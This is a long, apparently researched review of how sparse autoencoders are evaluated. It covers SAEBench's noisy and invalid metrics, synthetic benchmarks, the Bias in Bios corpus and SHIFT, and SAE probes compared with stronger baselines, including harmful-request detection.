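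Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic reconstruction measures, such as squared error. The others were RAVEL's combined score and two scores from the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, with one latent and with five. Another 12 scores showed weak evidence of a difference, and the remaining 15 showed none. SCR with 10 ablated latents had a share of 0.09.

If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, this share is roughly the fraction of a winner's measured lead that is real. If a variant led the others by 0.05 on SCR, in one training run scored once, about 0.045 of that lead would be due to chance. The estimate slightly understates the real fraction for scores that rise steadily during training, because V(snapshot) then includes some real improvement.

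On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training seeds produced a different best variant. These scores included SCR with 5, 10 and 50 ablated latents and TPP with 10, 20 and 100. A developer with only one run per variant could not have seen that the winner changed with the seed. The count is unremarkable, since three random choices among four variants would all differ 37.5 per cent of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin presents the count only as an illustration.

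The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. On a separate group of four SAEs that Chanin had trained to differ widely (two Matryoshka and two of the simpler BatchTopK design), the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. On the four similar variants it was 0.08, so a variant's rank on one metric barely predicted its rank on another. This may explain why SCR and TPP were best at different settings in the *Feature Hedging* sweep.

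Reconstruction error was by far the most consistent measure. The four variants ranked in the same order on it for all three seeds, and the one with the fewest inner groups came first. A developer who dealt with the noise by trusting the most repeatable score would therefore have moved away from the nested structure that gives Matryoshka SAEs their advantage on other tests.

### Scores that fall during training

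An SAE should get better as it trains. In the group with large differences, which trained on 1.5 billion tokens, sparse probing, RAVEL's combined score and automated interpretability all rose. TPP rose for every SAE when up to 10 latents were ablated but fell for every SAE when 50 or more were. SCR also fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were ablated. When 10 were ablated, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

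Chanin regards these declines as a clear sign that the metrics are faulty, but the declines could also be real. SAE training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and an SAE can achieve both by splitting a broad concept into many narrow latents, so professions or genders might become harder to isolate as training goes on. The language model experiments can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows the model's true features.

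### Checking scores against known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids that difficulty by generating artificial activations from a known list of 16,384 features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation x is the sum of the directions dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by a strength cᵢ, plus a constant b:

x = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

About 34 features are active at a time. Some 10,880 of all the features form trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent "dog" is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

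Two scores compare the SAE with the known answers. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the pairs match as closely as possible, then averages the similarity between their directions:

MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

Here wⱼ is the direction of latent j, and both directions have length one. Identical directions score 1, and directions at a 60-degree angle score 0.5.

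The F1 score tests whether latents are active at the right times. Precision P is the share of a latent's activations that occur when its feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. F1 can disagree with a measure of the latent's direction, because a latent that is active too often loses precision even if it points in exactly the right direction. Chanin counted a metric as valid if it tracked either measure.

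The artificial data also show that reconstruction, though a steady metric, can be a poor guide to how well an SAE recovers features. *SynthSAEBench* tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, subtracting what each explains before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations better than any other design but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved while MCC and F1 fell. *SynthSAEBench* calls this overfitting, meaning that the SAE exploited accidental overlaps between features, not that a developer exploited a test set.

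For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data (five designs at seven sparsity levels) and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. In one SCR task, a probe learns to detect feature 317 from examples in which feature 1,422 always accompanies it. The software then ablates the latents most strongly tied to feature 1,422 and checks whether the probe recovers.

| Artificial test | Rank correlation with MCC |
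|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | +0.60 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | +0.65 |
| SCR, 100 latents ablated | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 |

With 500 ablated latents, the SAEs that had recovered the features best tended to get the lowest SCR scores. With 10, SCR scores correlated well with feature recovery, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs still scored higher than an oracle SAE that Chanin constructed with latents exactly matching the first 4,096 features.

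Judging from the formula, the likely reason is that the oracle keeps a single unwanted feature in a single latent, so ablating the ten most relevant latents also removes nine features that should have been kept. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature across ten latents loses less. Ablating 500 latents removes about an eighth of the whole SAE.

The case against TPP is weaker. Its near-zero correlation when 10 latents are ablated comes from one artificial dataset. When the calculation also includes the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs, the correlation is 0.18 on that dataset but between 0.65 and 0.77 on three variations of it. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation varied from +0.90 to −0.10 across the variations, but each SCR figure comes from only five trained SAEs. With so few, a rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.5 if there were no true relationship.

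Sparse probing came out best, but it can miss a broken decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent activated at the right times but wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The shuffled SAE scored almost the same as the intact one on automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing, but its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero, and its TPP and RAVEL scores also dropped sharply. A suite without any ablation or intervention test would miss this fault.

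### What remains of the 30 to 40 per cent lead

Karvonen and colleagues had reported that SCR and absorption separated architectures most clearly, with Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30 to 40 per cent. They acknowledged that some of their other metrics were noisy. The audit, whose author co-wrote the SAEBench paper, recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

These positions are less contradictory than they look. The original comparison ablated 20 latents, and at that number SCR still correlated positively with MCC on the artificial data. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.263 with 20 ablated latents and had an s of 0.008, so its minimum reliable difference was about 0.031. A 30 per cent lead over that score would be 0.079, well above reseed noise. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered the known features best in *SynthSAEBench*, which doesn't use SCR. The broad ranking of architectures therefore looks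 sound, but the audit undermines using SCR to choose between similar designs, as well as any conclusion from SCR scores with 50 or more ablated latents.

The audit also has gaps. Its tests of whether metrics can tell SAEs apart used only Gemma-2-2B, and each SAE in the very different group was trained only once. The similar variants had three seeds each, the minimum for separating the sources of variance, and trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may not have finished learning. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because both need real language, and left out absorption and unlearning. Artificial data may also lack important properties of real activations. The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply.

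### How the procedure changes automated interpretability scores

Automated interpretability looked fairly steady in the audit, with an s of 0.004, but Chanin changed only the seed. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues changed the procedure itself in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026). Using SAEs for Pythia-160M and the open model Apertus-8B, they varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example excerpts, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures with everything else fixed.

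They tried four scoring methods. In detection, the closest to SAEBench's method, a judge model predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent responds, and in fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. In every case, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation than architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of excerpts alone accounted for 59 per cent and architecture for less than 7 per cent. Architecture's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of texts accounted for 50 per cent.

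To see whether individual latents kept their scores, van der Ben and colleagues calculated

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A reliability of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. When they redrew ten excerpts from a latent's 100 strongest, the reliability of detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. When they only reworded the descriptions, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93. The judge evidently responded to what a description meant, but the description depended heavily on which excerpts the first model saw.

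Average scores varied much less. The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. This fits with the audit, since SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents and independent errors in individual latents largely cancel. The instability matters most to someone who picks individual latents, for example to steer a model, because they are choosing the best of hundreds of noisy scores. Among 250 equally interpretable latents, the top score would be about 2.8s too high. For three of the four methods, including detection, the ten top-scoring latents from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

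Averages from different papers can still mislead. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the texts, so two teams could report very different results for the same SAE. Some of that range may be genuine, because a latent for programming code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why the top ten latents on two general web-text collections overlapped less than chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge model throughout and call their variance estimates approximate. They tested whether the scores are consistent, but not whether they measure interpretability.

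### Why tuning on these scores goes wrong

None of this is evidence that anyone has overfitted SAEBench. Chanin did not test SAEs that developers had tuned on the public tasks on fresh tasks. The reseed noise and the oracle's poor SCR result were both present when the suite came out, since the noise would be the same if nobody had ever tuned an SAE and the SCR result follows from how the test works.

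Noisy and invalid scores both make tuning unreliable, but they need different remedies. More measurement reduces noise. On SCR with 500 ablated latents, averaging five evaluations of each SAE would cut the expected inflation in the best of ten scores from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing a winner and then evaluating it again with a new seed takes fewer evaluations, and the new evaluation error is independent of the choice. To remove the luck of a good training run as well, the developer has to retrain the winning design.

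More measurement doesn't help when the score is invalid. If language models behave like the artificial data, a correlation of −0.64 means that in roughly seven out of ten pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher SCR score is worse. Averaging over more seeds would only make a developer choose the worse SAE more consistently. Testing on held-out SCR tasks wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the same SAE would probably score higher on those too.

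## The Bias in Bios corpus as a repeated test

Three of SAEBench's eight scores use biographies from Bias in Bios. Interpretability researchers were testing methods on this corpus before SAEBench came out, often with the same two professions, professor and nurse. A method that scores well on it may only be good at isolating gender in biographies rather than concepts in general.

### A dataset for studying bias in hiring

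In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied whether recruitment software that infers people's occupations from their online biographies treats men and women alike. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Such biographies are usually in the third person, so the researchers took a binary gender label from the pronouns. They removed the opening sentence, which states the job, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

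For each occupation, they measured a gender gap:

gap = share of women classified correctly − share of men classified correctly

A gap can make an existing imbalance worse. If 30 per cent of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60 per cent of the female surgeons and 70 per cent of the male ones, women make up only 27 per cent of the surgeons it finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gaps correlated with the gender make-up of each occupation, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.86 for three types of classifier. When they deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", the gaps shrank, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

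### The SHIFT test

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the same biographies to test SHIFT, a method for cases where the training labels cannot separate the cue a classifier should use from one it should ignore. They trained a probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only male professors and female nurses, so the probe could get every training label right by detecting either profession or gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

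SHIFT begins by estimating how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's success:

effect = m(x with the latent set to zero) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y|x)

C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x. If zeroing a latent lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is 0.41. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

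This left 67 influential latents. The researchers read the texts that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including several that promoted words associated with women. They chose these latents without using labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses, then set them to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies.

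| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT (55 latents, chosen by hand) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

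Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 per cent means it no longer relies on gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

The four groups are the same size, so the first two columns also give the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on people who break it. If P is profession accuracy and G is gender accuracy, then

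accuracy on male professors and female nurses = P + G − 0.5

accuracy on female professors and male nurses = P − G + 0.5

Before ablation, the probe was about 99 per cent accurate on people who fitted the gender pattern and 25 per cent accurate on those who broke it, so it was mostly detecting gender. Removing gender with SHIFT lowered the first figure to about 93 per cent and raised the second to about 85 per cent.

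SCR expresses such a change as a share of the possible improvement. For SHIFT without retraining, it would be

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86

With retraining, the score is just over 1, because SHIFT slightly outperforms the oracle. Later methods therefore have almost no room to improve on SHIFT for this pair of professions and this model.

### How later papers reused it

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score, the forerunner of SCR in SAEBench. In one version, a language model replaces the human reader. In a faster version, the software trains a second probe to detect gender and ranks each latent by

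score = (d · P)(a₁ − a₀)

Here d is the latent's direction, P is the gender probe's direction, and a₁ and a₀ are the latent's average activations on biographies with and without the target gender. If d · P is 0.5 and the averages are 4 and 0.2, the latent's score is 0.5 × (4 − 0.2) = 1.9.

The faster version drops SHIFT's main restriction. Among male professors and female nurses, gender labels and profession labels are identical, so a separate gender probe can only be trained on biographies that break the pattern. Marks and colleagues had included a similar procedure (third row of the table above) as a reference point with an unfair advantage. Dropping the restriction is reasonable for comparing SAEs, which was Karvonen and colleagues' aim, but a good score no longer shows that someone could remove an unwanted cue without labels for it.

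They also used test results to set up the test. They kept raising the number of ablated latents until the scores of different SAEs differed significantly. Checking for significance repeatedly makes a chance difference more likely to appear, though it favours no particular SAE. They also added architects and journalists to the original pair of professions, and chose pairs for which the biased probe reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on both labels.

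On the larger model Gemma-2-2B, their probes relied mainly on profession, so they ablated profession latents to improve gender classification. The direction and strength of the bias depended on the language model and on settings such as the probe's learning rate. Two papers can therefore both report removing a spurious cue from Bias in Bios even though one removed gender and the other profession.

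In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used the professor and nurse test to support specialised SAEs, which they fine-tune on text from one subject area. They took five examples from Bias in Bios, retrieved eight million tokens of similar text from the Pile and continued training general SAEs on it. They then ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. The development set can guide this choice only if it includes people who break the pattern, so the number of latents probably depended on balanced labels too.

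Specialisation raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent, the paper's headline gain of 12.5 points. After retraining, the specialised SAE's advantage was only half a point. All six accuracies for the general SAE, with and without retraining, are identical to those Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT with hand-picked latents, and Muhamed and colleagues appear to have reused those figures. If so, they tuned the number of ablated latents only for the specialised SAE, which may account for some of the 12.5-point gain.

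A second experiment supports specialisation more strongly. Muhamed and colleagues cut the general SAE to an eighth of its latents, and its worst-group accuracy after retraining fell to 57.1 per cent. Specialising the reduced SAE raised this to 88.5 per cent. Fine-tuning can evidently restore missing concepts, although the comparison is with a deliberately damaged SAE.

Gadgil and colleagues combined eight SAEs into one and ran the test on four pairs of professions: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. They used a gender probe to select the usual 20 latents. All the SAEs they compared did poorly, with normalised scores between 0.003 and 0.066. Even the best ensemble closed less than 7 per cent of the gap to the oracle.

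Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, returned to choosing latents by hand. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a sparse regression that predicts the label from the latents in one layer and gives most latents a weight of zero. The researchers then picked the gender-related latents from those with the largest weights and ablated 41 in Pythia-70M, 55 in Gemma-2-2B and 59 in Gemma-2-9B. Their Pythia results for the unmodified probe are identical to the 2024 figures for professors and nurses, which suggests that they used the same pair of professions. They mainly claim that their method is faster. On Pythia, it found the latents in 37 seconds, compared with 258 for SHIFT.

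| Paper | Professions | Number of latents ablated | Balanced labels used in choosing latents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Professor and nurse | 55, picked by hand | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Two pairs | Raised until SAEs differed | Yes, in the faster version |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Professor and nurse | Best of 1 to 200 | Yes |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Four pairs | 20, fixed in advance | Yes, through a gender probe |
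| Yin and colleagues | Probably professor and nurse | 41, 55 or 59, picked by hand | Not needed for picking by hand |

### Why gender is easy to isolate

In English, a few short words reveal the gender of a biography's subject. "She" appears in most biographies of women and few of men. The probes in the SHIFT experiments average the activations over every word, so a repeated pronoun has a large influence. A latent that responds only to "she" would rank high in SCR.

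An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, measures how much of SHIFT's effect comes from token-level latents. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT ablated came from the SAE on the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet processed it in context. Ablating those ten alone gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues had found a similar result, with 86 per cent from the embedding SAE alone and 88 per cent from the full set.

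The post also describes an experiment without an SAE. The researchers deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained a probe on the biased set using layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The probe reached 93.7 per cent, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. They conclude that an SAE could pass the test even if its latents represented only individual words. They attribute this to the dataset and don't regard it as evidence that SHIFT is a bad method.

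The comparison is less damaging to SHIFT when both methods use the same layer. SHIFT used a probe on layer 4, where it reached 93.1 per cent with retraining, compared with 86.5 per cent for deleting the obvious words. The SAE latents therefore did improve on deletion at that layer. But a user who only wanted a fair classifier could have deleted the words and used a probe on layer 1, without the SAE latents.

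Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem. SHIFT was designed to work without that knowledge, since a person could notice an unexpected latent and judge it irrelevant. Bias in Bios barely tests this ability, because researchers choose it knowing that gender is the unwanted cue. SCR's gender probe removes the need to discover the cue. The gender labels are also binary and clear-cut, whereas a cue such as flattery comes in degrees and may be hard even for people to label.

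### Harder versions of the test

De-Arteaga and colleagues' results on scrubbed text show that biographies still reveal gender after names and pronouns are removed. For example, a biography may mention that its subject is a mother of two. Names are also a strong cue. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues represented the names in the dataset as word embeddings, lists of numbers that capture how words are used, and sorted them into 12 clusters. Several clusters contained mostly women's names or mostly men's.

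This seems to conflict with the post's finding that deleting pronouns and titles was enough. The likely explanation is that professors' and nurses' biographies differ so much that, once the pronouns are gone, words about hospitals or doctorates predict the profession much better than the remaining traces of gender do. Some of the 28 occupations are much harder to tell apart, so weak traces of gender can still change the classifier's prediction. Running SHIFT on scrubbed biographies of two similar professions would be a more demanding test of whether an SAE represents the concept of gender and not only the words that mark it.

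*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of professions, although it did not test an interpretability method. The researchers trained classifiers on biographies in which gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99 per cent of the time in one group and 80 per cent in another, then reversed the link completely in the test data. They also mislabelled a quarter of the training data, which weakens the genuine signal. After ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 8.4 per cent for attorneys and paralegals to 77.3 per cent for rappers and paralegals. It averaged 28.3 per cent for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4 per cent for the five most different.

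They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises a classifier for relying on cues whose usefulness varies between groups. Average accuracy over the ten pairs rose from 43 to 79 per cent, but accuracy for attorneys and paralegals reached only 47.1 per cent. Results from one pair may therefore be weak evidence about another. Karvonen and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs could also exclude the hardest cases. A classifier with 8.4 per cent accuracy on people who break the pattern would average only 54 per cent on a balanced set, even with perfect accuracy on everyone else, and so would fall below their threshold of 60 per cent.

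Karvonen and colleagues also tested the SHIFT score without a gender cue, using Amazon reviews in which product category was linked to whether the review was positive. The categories came in pairs, such as books and CDs. They report that their findings, including the advantage of newer SAE designs over the original one, also held here. They left out Pythia-70M because its probes were poor at identifying product categories. The score therefore doesn't depend only on pronouns, although individual words such as "excellent" or "album" may give away much of the answer here too.

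Some cues are hard to remove because they carry relevant meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually accompanied praise and Adam Sandler usually accompanied criticism. A language model already associates these names with particular kinds of film. An ordinary classifier scored 87.0 per cent when the names matched the reviews and 57.4 per cent when they were misleading. A strong invariance penalty narrowed this range to 67.1–72.6 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle on the professor and nurse test, so that test hardly measures how well a method handles such a trade-off.

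### The case for a shared corpus

Bias in Bios has practical advantages that a more realistic test might lack. Every biography has labels for profession and gender, so researchers can set the correlation between them to any strength, then remove it to see what the classifier learned. An oracle trained on balanced data shows the best result they can reasonably expect. The text was written by real people for ordinary purposes, and the 28 occupations allow 378 pairs.

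Shared data also make results comparable. Because the papers used the same biographies, readers can see that Muhamed and colleagues' baseline matches an earlier result, or that two papers ablated different concepts. If each team had built its own test, readers could not tell whether a better result came from a better method or an easier dataset.

An easy test can also rule methods out. If an SAE cannot isolate gender when pronouns mark it clearly, it is unlikely to isolate something as subtle as deception. Individual neurons failed this test. Even when Marks and colleagues used balanced labels to choose 55 of them, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5 per cent.

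However, a low score can have a less serious cause. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did badly because it combines eight similar SAEs, which may contain several copies of each gender latent. Ablating 20 latents would then leave some copies in place even if each one represented gender perfectly. A failure is therefore only informative if it persists after ablating more latents, and Gadgil and colleagues report that bagging still trailed when they did this.

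### Whether rankings carry over

A narrow test can still be useful if it ranks methods in the same order as other tests. Yin and colleagues show that the order can change even on the same biographies. They compared SHIFT and CircuitLasso with two simpler approaches: a sparse probe on SAE latents, and a concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of chosen concepts.

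| Profession accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probe | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

Without retraining, both ablation methods beat the simpler approaches on Pythia-70M but lost to them by more than 12 points on the Gemma models. With retraining, CircuitLasso came first on all three models, about one point ahead of SHIFT. A researcher who tested only Pythia-70M, as Marks and colleagues first did, would have misjudged how ablation alone performs on larger models.

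In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, boosting came first, the single large SAE second and bagging third on all four pairs of professions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every test used the same SAEs and had gender as the unwanted cue. When the task was to detect a concept with one latent in other kinds of text, boosting came first only on news articles, while bagging came first on Amazon reviews, computer code and European Parliament proceedings. However, many of the confidence intervals overlap, and detecting a concept is a different task from removing one, so the change in order cannot be attributed to the biographies alone.

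The Amazon results are closer to a direct test because the task stays the same. They suggest that large differences between SAE designs hold across datasets. But Karvonen and colleagues compared the two datasets by plotting scores against sparsity and did not report how closely the rankings of individual SAEs agreed, so it is unclear whether the small differences that developers usually tune for would also hold.

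None of these comparisons measures adaptive overfitting. A direct test would need new biographies of the same kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues published the code that built the dataset, so researchers could run it on web crawls made after 2018 and score the existing SAEs again with every setting unchanged. A larger drop in score among the SAEs tuned most heavily on the old biographies would suggest overfitting, while a similar drop across all the SAEs would probably mean that the new biographies are just harder.

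## Weak baselines and selective reporting

Fresh biographies would expose a method that had overfitted the old ones, but not a comparison that was unfair from the start. Suppose a team tunes its new SAE carefully and runs the established one on default settings. The reported gain then has two parts:

reported gain = (new tuned − old tuned) + (old tuned − old default)

When a team compares its new SAE with a poorly tuned old one, the reported gain includes both real progress and the points the old SAE would gain from tuning, which the team wrongly credits to its own design. If the old SAE scores 70 by default and 76 when tuned, and the new one scores 77, the team reports a gain of seven points but has improved on the tuned SAE by only one. New data of the same kind would show roughly the same seven points, because the old SAE would be just as badly tuned there. A team also overstates its progress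 when it leaves out a simpler method or gives that method less information than the new one. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested SAEs against stronger baselines, and much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared.

### Ordinary probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. If each latent represents one concept, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer examples and pick up less noise. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, and ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B.

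The SAE probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on latents selected in the same way as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, with ten settings tried for each. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

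Choosing the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who picks a method for each dataset by its validation score:

benefit of SAEs = test AUC (best of baselines and SAE probes) − test AUC (best of baselines)

The benefit can be negative, because an SAE probe may win on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs did no better under harder conditions:

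| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average benefit |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average benefit |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with changes such as a new language | Often worse than logistic regression |

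One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers shifted the data by translating the sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the sparsity of their SAEs after looking at average test scores on these same datasets, which could only help the SAEs. But the design also favored the baselines, which could use five kinds of classifier, while the SAE probes could use only one. They concede that more work on SAE probes might change the result.

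They also traced how a weak baseline had made SAEs look better. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation on a sample of datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The baseline, however, still saw only the last token. They then gave it access to the whole text:

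score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns a direction q that sets each token's weight and a direction v that detects the concept. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. Anthropic's baseline also covered the whole text, but it took the maximum of each raw dimension across tokens. Taking the maximum suits latents better than raw activations, because a single raw dimension usually means little on its own.

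These win rates rest on few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in data. One latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

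Another SAE result partly held up. A latent flagged ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences, but the latent was much more accurate on the mislabelled examples. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

### Prompts and simple vectors

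AxBench, the steering benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, began as a test of SAEs against simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in text and of steering a model towards them. One of the simplest was difference in means:

v = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

To detect the concept, the software measures how far a new activation points along v. To steer, it adds a multiple of v to the model's activations. Each steered answer gets a rating from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the benchmark takes their harmonic mean:

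steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and one that ignores the concept scores 0 however fluent it is. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
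| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAE's weakness at detection came from using the wrong latent. Difference in means needs labelled examples, and using them to choose the SAE latent as well closed about 90 per cent of the gap between the two methods. An unfair comparison can therefore make a new method look worse than it is, as well as better. Choosing the latent with labelled examples did not help at steering, where prompting was far ahead of both the SAE and difference-in-means vectors.

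Prompting is a contested baseline for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, though they accept that it matters for most practical uses. Prompting is the obvious alternative for someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball, but a successful prompt doesn't show a researcher whether a particular latent affects the model's output.

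### Detecting harmful requests

In a 2025 post on negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test closer to safety work. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect users' harmful intent, even in requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from different datasets, including jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Some of the test examples were harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful prompt.

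An ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar examples than probes on a few SAE latents, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected the opposite, because probes on a few latents would be less able to learn accidental cues. Single latents could not fit even the training set, and probes with about 20 latents worked well on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

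To test whether the SAEs had lost relevant information, the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, using reconstructions instead of the activations themselves lowered AUC by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that mattered for generalising.

The linear probe was so close to perfect that no SAE could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. An SAE had also helped the researchers clean the data. They noticed a latent for question marks and realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this cue before the final comparison, and acknowledge that the probe might otherwise have learned it and generalised less well.

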